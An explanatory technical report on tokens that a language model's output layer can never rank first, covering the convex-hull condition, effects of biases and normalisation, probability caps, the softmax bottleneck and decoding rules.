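# Tokens a language model can never rank first, and what they mean for controlling its output

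## How a language model chooses its next token

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark, or a control marker such as the one that ends a reply, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. At each step, the model scores every token in the vocabulary, and a separate rule uses the scores to pick one. To compute the scores, the model reduces its whole input to one vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with the vector it stores for each token. The better the two vectors match, the higher the token's score.

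In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain how some arrangements of a language model's stored vectors leave a token that no input can make the model's first choice. They call these never-first tokens "unargmaxable", after argmax, the operation of picking the highest-scoring item.

Tokens that can never rank first could help developers control a model's output. If a developer could prove that the token a harmful text has to start with never ranks first, the proof would hold for every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought to test. The same geometry could also do harm if the token that can never rank first is one the model needs in order to refuse. How useful such a proof is depends on exactly how the model gets from the prompt to the chosen token.

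### From text to hidden state

Before the neural network runs, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary (0xkato.xyz, *How LLMs Actually Work*). The same text can often be cut in more than one way. Each number selects a row from a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token. Every row has length d, the width of the model. The network's layers transform these rows and mix in information from earlier positions, until the last position holds a vector from which the model can score candidates for the next token.

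One more operation comes before the scoring. Models normalise the final vector, in most cases with one of two methods. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and the offset:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

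Here γ is the list of learned weights and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Software adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero; for the Qwen3 models, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default of one millionth. Ignoring that constant, the division gives every vector the same length, √d, which is about 72 when d = 5,120. The weights γ then stretch or shrink each coordinate by the same factors for every input. So the vectors that reach the output layer all lie on a stretched sphere, and no input can produce a vector in large parts of d-dimensional space.

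The term hidden state, written h below, means the vector after this final normalisation.

### From hidden state to scores

The output layer is another table, the unembedding matrix, with one row of length d for each token. The score of token i, called its logit, is the dot product of its row wᵢ with the hidden state. This dot product is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Some models also add to each logit a bias bᵢ that does not depend on the input.

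Without a bias: zᵢ = wᵢ · h

With a bias: zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) write the output layer of current language models without a bias. Grivas and colleagues include the bias so their analysis can cover any released model.

In two dimensions, we can draw the hidden state as an arrow from the origin and each token's row as a dot. If we slide a ruler across the page in the arrow's direction, keeping it at a right angle to the arrow, it reaches the dots in order of increasing logit. The last dot it reaches belongs to the token with the highest logit.

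Take three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with these rows and no bias, and let the hidden state be (1, 0.5):

| Token | Row | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 |
| no | (0, 2) | 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| maybe | (−1, −1) | −1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = −1.5 |

"Yes" has the highest logit. Doubling the hidden state's length doubles all three logits and keeps their order the same, so without a bias, only the hidden state's direction determines which token ranks first. With a bias, its length matters too. If "no" has a bias of 1.5, its logit rises to 2.5, ahead of "yes" at 2. Doubling the hidden state to (2, 1) then raises "yes" to 4 and "no" to only 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so "yes" ranks first again. Grivas and colleagues point out that with a bias, a token may rank first for some vectors in theory but never in the running model, because the network cannot produce vectors of the required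 size.

The learned weights γ cause no such complication. Multiplying the entries of the hidden state by γ before the dot product gives the same logit as multiplying the entries of the token's row by γ, so anyone analysing a model can fold the weights into the table. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the code of the open model Kimi K3 similarly folds the RMSNorm weights into a learned projection at another point in the network.

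The logits become probabilities through a function called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one:

Without a bias: pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

With a bias: pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. In the example, "yes" gets about 72%, "no" 26% and "maybe" 2%.

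### How large the tables are

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions. The published configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, include both numbers. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, lists them on the model card of Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August 2026. Interfaze reproduces the card of the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T. The figures for DeepSeek's two V4 models come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which rounds the vocabulary to 128K; NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config* has the exact default, 129,280. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, also rounds. The last row of the table shows the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) for comparison.

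| Model | Width d | Vocabulary | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5,120 | 248,320 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 8,192 | 248,320 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 129,280 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 128K | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 160K | 22–23 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 65 |

These models are recent, but not all are the newest. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a width of 5,120, and Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Godey and Artzi describe the width as commonly "orders of magnitude smaller" than the vocabulary, but between one and two orders of magnitude is more accurate for the models in the table.

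The Qwen figures are labelled "padded". Developers often round the number of rows up to a size that suits the hardware, so a padded table can have rows that don't stand for any piece of text, though nearly all of them do. The unembedding matrix of Qwen3.8-27B holds about 1.27 billion numbers. Some models save space by using one table as both the embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix, which is called weight tying. *Building intuition about LLM parameter counts* (2026) reports that a hobbyist's rebuild of GPT-2 with separate matrices had 77 million parameters in those two matrices before any Transformer layers were added.

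### Decoding rules

The network computes the logits, and a decoding rule then uses them to choose the next token. The rule is a short piece of ordinary software that whoever runs the model can change at will.

Greedy decoding always emits the token with the highest logit. In the example it emits "yes" every time the hidden state is (1, 0.5).

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The software divides every logit by a setting called the temperature, T, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and makes the top-ranked token more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and shifts probability toward lower-ranked tokens.

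Two common additions to sampling exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from the most probable down, until their probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then set the probability of every other token to zero for that step, rescale the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to one, and draw the next token from them.

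Here is what each rule does with the same three logits, 2, 1 and −1.5:

| Rule | yes | no | maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.08% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| T = 1 with top-k, k = 2 | 73% | 27% | 0 |
| T = 1 with top-p, p = 0.7 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, "yes" alone passes the 70% threshold, so top-p sampling behaves like greedy decoding for this step. With another hidden state, it might keep all three tokens. The tokens that the cut-offs exclude change from one step to the next.

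Developers of current models mostly recommend sampling. For Qwen3.8-27B in its default mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, Qwen suggests a temperature of 1.0 with p = 0.95 and k = 20. For direct answers, it suggests a temperature of 0.7 with p = 0.80 and k = 20. Moonshot AI ran all its tests of *Kimi K3* at a temperature of 1.0, with p = 0.95 for single-step tasks and p = 1.0 for tasks in which the model works as an agent. At p = 1.0, the cutoff excludes no tokens from sampling. These settings matter for control because they are not greedy, and a theorem about which token ranks first bears directly on greedy decoding.

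### Never first and never produced

Because the exponential of any number is greater than zero, softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, though a computer may round an extremely small probability down to zero. The model may therefore still produce a token that never ranks first, as a fourth token in the example illustrates.

On the sheet of paper, the dots for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are the corners of a triangle. The triangle, including its edges and interior, is the convex hull of the three rows. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the rows, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. For more dots, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. The definition by weighted averages also applies in 5,120 dimensions.

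Now add the token "perhaps", with the row (0.5, 0.5). This point lies inside the triangle, since it equals 0.375 times the row of "yes" plus 0.375 times the row of "no" plus 0.25 times the row of "maybe". A token inside the triangle can never rank first when there is no bias. With the hidden state (1, 0.5), the logit of "perhaps" is 0.75, third behind "yes" and "no". Greedy decoding will not emit it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 emits it 17% of the time.

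Top-k sampling does not reliably remove "perhaps" either. If the hidden state is (1, −0.5), the logits are 2 for "yes", 0.25 for "perhaps", −0.5 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". Although "perhaps" can never rank first, it ranks second here, so sampling with k = 2 can still select it.

Even greedy decoding can emit "perhaps" if the software adjusts the logits before picking a token. Qwen also recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 for direct answers. This setting discourages repetition by subtracting a fixed amount from the logit of every token already in the output. Suppose "yes" and "no" have both appeared and the hidden state is again (1, 0.5). Their logits fall from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and −0.5, while the logit of "perhaps" stays at 0.75, so greedy decoding picks "perhaps".

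## The exact condition for a token never to rank first

The token "perhaps" could never rank first because its row lay inside the triangle formed by the rows of "yes", "no" and "maybe". The same test works for any token in any number of dimensions. For a model without a bias, the condition is this:

A token never ranks first exactly when its row is a weighted average of the other tokens' rows.

Ranking first means having the strictly highest logit, so a tie for the top does not count. In symbols, token i never ranks first exactly when there are weights λⱼ, none of them negative, with

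wᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ wⱼ and Σⱼ λⱼ = 1,

where both sums leave out token i itself. Leaving it out matters, because every row trivially lies in the convex hull of a set that contains it. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, use the same test to define a vertex, or corner, of a hull: a point outside the convex hull of all the others. The tokens that can rank first are the ones whose rows are corners.

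### Why the condition is exact

Suppose first that wᵢ is a weighted average of the other rows. Taking the dot product of both sides with a hidden state h gives

zᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ zⱼ,

so the token's logit is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one other token has a logit as high or higher. This holds for every h, and so for every prompt. An average cannot fall below its smallest member either, so such a token can never rank strictly last.

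Now suppose that wᵢ is not a weighted average of the other rows. It then lies outside their convex hull, and the hull has a point p closest to it. Let the hidden state be the arrow from p to the row, h = wᵢ − p. No point q of the hull can lie further than p in the direction of h. If one did, a small step from p towards q would stay inside the hull and come closer to wᵢ, but p is already the closest point. So for every other token j,

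wⱼ · h ≤ p · h = wᵢ · h − |h|²,

where |h| is the length of h. Token i beats every other token by at least |h|², which is greater than zero. Geometrically, a flat wall at a right angle to h separates the row from all the others, and mathematicians call it a separating hyperplane.

Without a bias, multiplying h by 10 multiplies the lead by 10, and a large enough lead brings the token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. So either some other token scores at least as high for every hidden state, or some hidden states make the token almost certain. The network may not be able to produce those hidden states, however.

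The geometry is older than language models. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the ways an art judge can rank paintings by a weighted sum of their numerical attributes. If one point lies in the middle of a triangle formed by three others, Cover noted, "no linear weighting can rank the center point first or last". Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, proved the condition for recommender systems, with films in place of tokens and a user vector in place of the hidden state.

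Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) brought the idea to language models in *Stolen Probability*. An infrequent word such as "America", their example, often has a short row, which may lie inside the hull. The model then cannot give the word a high probability, even after "the United States of", where the context leaves little doubt. Their theorem covers rows strictly inside the hull. In an appendix, they add that the probability of a token whose row is a corner of the hull can approach 1, and they treat rows on the hull's surface separately.

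### Four tokens in two dimensions

Let the rows be A = (4, 0), B = (−2, 3), C = (−2, −3) and D = (1, 0). The first three are the corners of a triangle, and D lies inside it:

D = A/2 + B/4 + C/4

The first coordinate is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the second is 0 + 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Here are the logits for six hidden states:

| Hidden state | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | A |
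| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | B |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | C |
| (−1, 0) | −4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | B and C tie |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | −8 | 1 | A and B tie |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 0.3 | A |

In every line, D's logit is half of A's plus a quarter of B's plus a quarter of C's. At least one of A, B and C has a higher logit than D at every hidden state except (0, 0), where all four tokens tie at zero. No single token always outranks D, since D beats B and C when the hidden state is (1, 0) and beats A when it is (−1, 0).

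The same result follows from the winning regions, which are the sets of hidden states for which each token ranks first. A's region is a wedge of about 127 degrees around the direction (1, 0), and B's and C's are wedges of about 117 degrees each. The three wedges fill the plane except for the lines between them, so D has no winning region.

### How much probability such a token can get

D can still have a sizeable probability, and the weights in the average determine how large it can get. The bound below is original to this report, though it rests on a standard formula.

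The bound uses the entropy of the weights, H = −Σⱼ λⱼ ln λⱼ, which measures how evenly they are spread. H is zero if one token has all the weight and ln k if k tokens share it equally.

The standard formula is the variational formula for log-sum-exp. For any set of logits, ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) equals the largest value that Σⱼ λⱼ zⱼ + H can take over all possible choices of weights. Any particular choice therefore gives a lower bound. Choosing the weights that produce wᵢ, and again leaving token i out of the sums, gives

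ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ≥ Σⱼ λⱼ zⱼ + H = zᵢ + H.

So the exponentials of the other tokens' logits add up to at least exp(H) times that of token i. Putting this into softmax gives the cap:

pᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(H))

For D, the weights ½, ¼ and ¼ have entropy 1.5 × ln 2, or about 1.04, so exp(H) is about 2.83 and the cap is about 26%. D reaches this cap at the hidden state (0.1155, 0), where the probabilities are 36.9% for A, 18.5% each for B and C, and 26.1% for D.

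In a real vocabulary, a row inside the hull can usually be written as a weighted average of other rows in many ways. Each average gives a valid cap on the token's probability, and the one whose weights have the highest entropy gives the lowest cap. No lower cap is valid, because some hidden states bring the token's probability arbitrarily close to this one. Curmei and colleagues express the highest reachable probability of a recommendation as a minimisation involving log-sum-exp. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and the same calculation works for a token.

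The tightest cap on a never-first token's probability always lies between one divided by the vocabulary size and one half. It equals the lower bound when the token's row is the unweighted average of all the other rows, and the upper bound when the row is identical to another token's. If the vocabulary has at least three tokens, a never-first token's probability stays below one half at every hidden state.

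Without a bias, the cap holds at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by T has the same effect as dividing the hidden state by T, and the cap applies to every hidden state. Raising the temperature can increase D's probability, but never above 26%.

When the hidden state is long, D's probability is well below the cap. It is 4.7% at (1, 0) and 0.25% at (2, 0). As Demeter and colleagues point out, the probability of a token strictly inside the hull falls towards zero as the hidden state gets longer. In two dimensions, RMSNorm with all its learned weights equal to 1 would fix the length at √2, where D's probability never exceeds about 7%.

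### What a bias changes

With a bias, the position of the row no longer settles the question. Dean and colleagues state and prove the exact condition in an appendix. A token never ranks first exactly when some set of weights satisfies two requirements at once:

wᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ wⱼ and bᵢ ≤ Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼ

A token can never rank first exactly when its row equals a weighted average of the other tokens' rows and its bias is no larger than the average of their biases taken with the same weights. If several sets of weights reproduce the row, only one of them has to satisfy the bias condition.

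One direction of the proof uses the same averaging argument as before. If both requirements hold, the token's logit is at most the weighted average of the other logits, so it cannot be the strict maximum.

Dean and colleagues use linear programming duality for the other direction, but the idea can be pictured. Suppose each token is a pole standing on the floor at the position of its row, with its bias as the height, and a sheet is stretched tightly over the tops of all the poles except pole i. The condition holds when pole i stands under the sheet and does not poke through it. If pole i pokes through or stands beyond the sheet's edge, we can tilt a flat board to pass below the top of pole i and above the tops of all the others. The board's slope, with its sign reversed, is a hidden state that puts token i first.

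In the four-token example, raising D's bias to 1.5 and leaving the others at zero allows D to rank first. Only one weighted average of the other tokens' rows equals D's row, and the same weights give their biases an average of 0, which is less than 1.5. At the hidden state (0, 0), D's logit is 1.5 and the others are 0.

Demeter and colleagues treated the bias as irrelevant, arguing that it can change the effect only by a constant factor and leaves the probability of interior words bounded. They also found small biases in one of their models, averaging −0.13 for interior words and 0.02 for the rest. Grivas and colleagues object that this analysis does not cover output layers with a bias, and extend the search for tokens that can never rank first to such layers.

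Both sides have a point, because they are making claims about different things. Repeating the derivation of the cap with biases gives, at a temperature of 1,

pᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(H + s)), where s = Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼ − bᵢ.

For D, with its bias of 1.5, s is −1.5 and the cap is about 61%. D's probability is still capped well below 1, as Demeter and colleagues say, but the constant factor is large enough to put D first, and greedy decoding always picks the token that ranks first. The biases in their model are small on average, but that does not rule out the same result for individual words.

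### Why the length of the hidden state now matters

Token i ranks above token j when (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0. Without biases, only the direction of h affects the ranking, so each region where a token ranks first is a cone that extends from the origin without end. With biases, the boundaries don't have to pass through the origin, and they can enclose a region on all sides.

This happens to D. With a bias of 1.5, D ranks first only when the hidden state is inside the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 0). No point in this triangle is more than about 1.12 from the origin. If normalisation fixes the length of every hidden state at √2, or about 1.41, they all fall outside the triangle, so D never ranks first in the running model even though it passes the mathematical test for being able to.

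Grivas and colleagues illustrate the general effect by counting how many of the 24 orders of four tokens can occur in two dimensions. The count is 12 without a bias and 18 with one, and the extra six orders come from closed regions.

A model with no bias in its output layer can still have something that behaves like one, namely LayerNorm's learned offset, or shift, written δ here. If x̂ is the vector just before the learned weights γ and the shift, the hidden state is γ ⊙ x̂ + δ, and the logit splits in two:

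zᵢ = (wᵢ ⊙ γ) · x̂ + wᵢ · δ

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this rearrangement to recover a model's final-layer parameters from its outputs. The second term does not depend on the input, so it acts as a bias on token i.

This kind of bias cannot make a token rank first if its row is an average of other rows. If wᵢ is such an average, then wᵢ · δ is the same average of the other tokens' shift terms, and the bias test holds with equality. But the shift can keep a corner from ever ranking first. If the hidden states lie on a circle of radius √2 and the whole circle is shifted by (3, 0), A ranks first everywhere on the circle, so B and C never do, even though both are corners.

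LayerNorm's subtraction of the average also confines x̂ to d − 1 dimensions. To test a LayerNorm model exactly, we must multiply the rows by γ, project them onto those d − 1 dimensions, and treat wᵢ · δ as the biases. A row that was a corner in d dimensions may land inside the hull after projection. Whether any x̂ could then rank its token first depends on its bias, and the fixed length of x̂ limits this further.

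### Hard cases

If two tokens have identical rows and no bias, each row is a weighted average of the others, with all the weight on its twin. Neither token can rank strictly first, but they can tie for first. Greedy decoding then has to break the tie, for instance by taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, so it can still output a token that never ranks strictly first. Deleting either twin may let the other rank strictly first. If the twins have different biases, the one with the smaller bias always scores lower by the same amount, so it cannot even tie for first.

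A row midway between two others is another borderline case. The point M = (1, 1.5) is halfway between A and B, on the edge of the triangle. Its logit is the average of theirs, so it can share first place only when A and B tie. At the hidden state (1, 2), all three have a logit of 4. The weights ½ and ½ have entropy ln 2, so M's probability is capped at 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Demeter and colleagues reach the same figure by counting the rows that tie with M. If we keep doubling (1, 2), M's probability approaches one third, while D's approaches zero.

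A small change can remove this property. If we move M outwards by 0.01, at a right angle to the edge, it becomes a corner. A hidden state of length 72 pointing in the same direction then gives M a lead of 0.72 over A and B and a probability of about 51%.

If there is no bias, a token whose row is all zeros has a logit of zero for every hidden state. Whether it can rank first depends on the other rows. With A, B and C as above, it can't, because (0, 0) is the average of the three rows, so the token's probability never exceeds a quarter. If the rows are instead A = (9, 0), B = (3, 3) and C = (3, −3), their logits at the hidden state (−1, 0) are −9, −3 and −3, so the token with the row of zeros ranks first.

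The second triangle is the first one moved five units to the right. Moving every row by the same amount adds the same number to every logit, which changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities. But the row of zeros didn't move with the others, so it ended up outside the triangle. Whether a token can rank first depends on where its row lies relative to the other rows, not on the row's length alone.

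If all the rows have the same length and no two are identical, however, every token can rank first, because a hidden state that points along a token's own row gives that token the highest logit. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) uses this fact to explain a benefit of LayerNorm inside the network, where attention layers compare vectors called queries and keys. Scaling all the keys to one length ensures that each can get the highest attention score. The final normalisation before the output layer does not ensure that every token can rank first, because it fixes the length of the hidden state and does not change the rows of the unembedding matrix.

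If all token vectors are distinct and have the same length, every token can rank first, even in two dimensions, because distinct points on a circle are all corners of their convex hull. A narrow output layer can therefore let every token rank first, which fits Godey and Artzi's finding that the limit on matrix rank does not affect top-ranked predictions.

Curmei and colleagues show that one extra dimension can let every item in a recommender system rank first, because it can be used to give all the item vectors equal length. Applied to the four tokens, their construction gives each row a third coordinate that makes its length 4. That coordinate is 0 for A, about 1.73 for B and C, and about 3.87 for D. The logits are unchanged when the hidden state's third coordinate is 0, but D ranks first when the hidden state is (0, 0, 1).

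Some models also reshape the logits before applying softmax. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a soft cap that replaces each final logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30). Because tanh always rises, from −1 to 1, the new logits lie between −30 and 30 and stay in the same order. The cap therefore doesn't change which tokens can never rank first.

The entropy bound on probability no longer holds, because D's capped logit is not the weighted average of the other capped logits. At the hidden state (100, 0), A has a raw logit of 400 and D has 100. The soft cap turns these into almost exactly 30 and about 29.92, while B and C fall to nearly −30. D's probability is now about 48%, far above its previous limit of 26% but still below A's. At even longer hidden states, a computer may round both logits to 30, so that D ties for first.

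## What a narrow output layer forbids and what it leaves possible

A token can never rank first if its row in the output layer is badly placed, which is a separate defect from the layer having too few dimensions. Qwen3.8-27B scores 248,320 tokens with vectors of length 5,120, but even two dimensions can be enough to let every token rank first, and an output layer with thousands can still contain a token that never does. The literature often conflates the two defects. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for instance, cites the work of Grivas and colleagues on never-first tokens among its evidence that the "softmax bottleneck" limits what models can express.

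### The softmax bottleneck

The softmax bottleneck is a limit on whole probability distributions. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked whether a model can exactly reproduce a table with one row for each context (the text so far) and one column for each token. Each entry is the logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next.

The answer depends on the table's rank, which is the smallest number of its rows from which we can build all the others by scaling and adding. Every logit is a dot product of two vectors of length d, so a model's table of logits has rank at most d. To turn logits into log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by one. The model's log-probabilities therefore have rank at most d + 1. If L is the table of true log-probabilities, the theorem follows:

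If d < rank(L) − 1, the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context.

Improving the layers below the output layer doesn't raise the limit on the model's rank, because the argument holds for any hidden states. Adding a bias raises the limit by one more.

Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If the network can produce whatever hidden state it needs for each context, a model without a bias can match L exactly once d reaches the lowest rank we can get by adding a constant to each row of L. That rank is either rank(L) or rank(L) − 1. Godey and Artzi state the condition as rank(L) ≤ d + 1, which is slightly too loose. For example, with three tokens and d = 1, suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% in one context and 20%, 30% and 50% in another. Then L has rank 2, which equals d + 1. But when d = 1, the ratio of the gap between the first two logits to the gap between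 the last two must be the same in every context. The true ratios are about 1.26 and 0.79, so no one-dimensional output layer without a bias fits both contexts.

The theorem does not concern which token a model ranks first. A model with the wrong distribution may still rank every likely token correctly and misjudge only the probability of some low-ranked token.

### Pairs that cannot both lead

With a vocabulary of V tokens and no bias, the bottleneck forces the logits to satisfy at least V − d − 1 independent equations at every hidden state. For Qwen3.8-27B, that is at least 243,199 equations. If we move the negative terms to the other side and rescale, each equation sets a weighted average of the logits for one group of tokens equal to a weighted average for another group.

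The number of dimensions determines how many equations there must be, and the arrangement of the rows determines which tokens are on each side. In the four-token example, D's logit equals half of A's plus a quarter each of B's and C's. D is alone on its side, so it can never rank first. An equation with two or more tokens on each side prevents all the tokens on one side from outranking all those on the other, but it does not by itself keep any of them from ranking first.

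The hull condition extends to groups of tokens. A group can take the top places, with every member strictly ahead of every token outside the group, exactly when the convex hull of the group's rows does not touch the convex hull of the remaining rows. The proof again uses a hyperplane that separates the two hulls.

Words for related things can produce such equations. In a classic observation about word vectors, the difference between "boy" and "girl" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". Suppose that it is exact and that the rows are the corners of a square:

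| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) |
| queen | (−1, 1) |
| boy | (1, −1) |
| girl | (−1, −1) |

Each token is a corner, so each can rank first. Suppose a story about a boy and a queen has reached the words "The first to speak was the". A good model should give "boy" and "queen" about 50% each. But the rows of "boy" and "queen" add up to (0, 0), and so do those of "king" and "girl". The two pairs therefore always have the same total logit, so "boy" and "queen" cannot both outrank "king" and "girl". If the model gives "boy" and "queen" equal probabilities, neither can exceed 25%. Under the usual training loss, the model best fits an even split between them by giving each of the four words 25%.

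According to Godey and Artzi's summary, Chang and McCallum showed in 2022 that a single hidden state cannot be close to the vectors of all the plausible next words at once, so a model cannot represent some distributions with several peaks.

A third dimension removes the obstacle here. If its coordinate is 1 for "boy" and "queen" and −1 for "king" and "girl", the hidden state (0, 0, 3) gives "boy" and "queen" a probability of 49.9% each. In a model with thousands of dimensions, four rows will hardly ever satisfy such an equation exactly. If they miss it by a small vector r, the two pairs' total logits differ by r · h, and the pair can lead when the hidden state h is large enough in the direction of r. A near-miss therefore makes the pair harder to produce but doesn't rule it out, although other tokens may still outrank it.

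### Repairs that leave never-first tokens in place

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden states for the same context, turns each into a probability distribution with the same unembedding matrix, and averages the distributions. One hidden state can then give "boy" a high probability and another can do the same for "queen", so that each word gets about half in the average. Averaging the hidden states instead would not work, because the result is a single hidden state with the same limit on rank as before.

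The log-probabilities of a mixture can have any rank, so the theorem no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus for language models, the mixture lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4. It did so with fewer parameters than the old model, 22 million against 24 million.

A mixture still cannot put D first, however. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. At every hidden state, this gives

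p(D) ≤ p(A)/2 + p(B)/4 + p(C)/4.

Averaging several distributions preserves the inequality, so at least one of A, B and C is always at least as probable as D. The same argument applies to any token whose row lies inside the hull. A mixture of softmaxes that shares one unembedding matrix therefore breaks the softmax bottleneck, but it still can't rank any of the never-first tokens first.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) passes each logit through a learned increasing function before softmax. This can also raise the rank, but like Gemma 2's soft cap, it keeps the logits in the same order, so tokens that could never come first still can't.

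### Counting the possible rankings

Grivas and colleagues' count of 12 possible orders for four tokens in two dimensions follows from a recurrence that Cover proved in 1967. Let Q(n, d) be the number of strict orders that n tokens can have in d dimensions without a bias, when the rows are in general position (they have no special alignments, such as parallel sides). Then

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1).

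To see why, add one token to n − 1 others. The new token ties with each of the old ones along a flat boundary through the origin, so there are n − 1 boundaries, each with one dimension fewer than the space. Along a boundary, the two tied tokens count as one, so the boundary passes through Q(n − 1, d − 1) regions and cuts each in two.

Two tokens have two possible orders in any number of dimensions, and any larger number of tokens on a line also has two, one for each direction. So:

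Q(3, 2) = Q(2, 2) + 2 × Q(2, 1) = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6

Q(4, 2) = Q(3, 2) + 3 × Q(3, 1) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12

Four tokens have 24 conceivable orders, so half are impossible. Which half depends on the arrangement. In the example with D inside the triangle, the 12 impossible orders are exactly those with D first or last. If the four rows are instead the corners of an irregular four-sided figure, 12 orders are again impossible, but every token can rank first. The number of dimensions is the same in both cases, and so is the number of lost orders. (The perfect square above allows only eight orders. Its opposite sides are parallel, so two pairs of tokens change places at once.)

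A narrow output layer makes almost every order of a full vocabulary impossible. The number of conceivable orders of 248,320 tokens has about 1.23 million digits, while the number that any one matrix allows in 5,120 dimensions has fewer than 56,000 digits. All the tokens may still be able to rank first.

### Every token first in two dimensions

Godey and Artzi prove that an output layer with two or more dimensions can give the most likely token in any context a probability as close as we like to the correct one, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This is a stronger result than showing that each token has a region where it ranks first.

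The proof places the rows of the output matrix at distinct points on a circle of radius 1. In each context, the hidden state points along the row of the token that should rank first, and its length is adjustable. When the length is close to zero, each of the V tokens has a probability of about 1/V. As the length increases, the top token's probability rises smoothly toward 1, passing through every value in between. The most likely token's true probability is always at least 1/V, so some length matches it exactly or as closely as we like. The same matrix works for all contexts. For more than two dimensions, the proof sets the extra coordinates to zero.

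The proposition guarantees that some matrix works, but not that training will produce one. In the four-token example, which also has two dimensions, D never ranks first. Godey and Artzi also report that models struggle to learn even simple patterns that the proposition's construction shows they could represent.

The circle is also useless in practice for a large vocabulary. If we space 248,320 rows evenly around it, the angle between neighbours is about 0.000025 radians. A token's lead over its nearest neighbours is then about 0.3 billionths of the hidden state's length, so a lead of one logit requires a hidden state more than three billion units long. In two dimensions, however, RMSNorm with weights of 1 would fix that length at about 1.41. First place is easy to reach in a real model because the large number of dimensions lets rows point in very different directions.

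### Rows placed at random

A matrix of random numbers rarely has never-first tokens unless it is very narrow. Suppose that every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the hidden state equal the row of token i. That token's logit is the squared length of its row, which is about d. The other tokens' logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about √d, and the largest of V such numbers is about √(2d × ln V). Token i therefore wins along its own direction when d > √(2d × ln V), or

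d > 2 ln V.

For 10,000 tokens, this threshold is about 18 dimensions. For the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, it is about 25.

The estimate is for a typical row, but some rows are shorter. With 10,000 tokens, we need about 46 dimensions before we expect every token to win along its own direction. That is more than necessary, because a token that loses along its own direction may win in another. In simulations with 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues found that we should expect no never-first tokens above about 30 dimensions, which is between the two figures.

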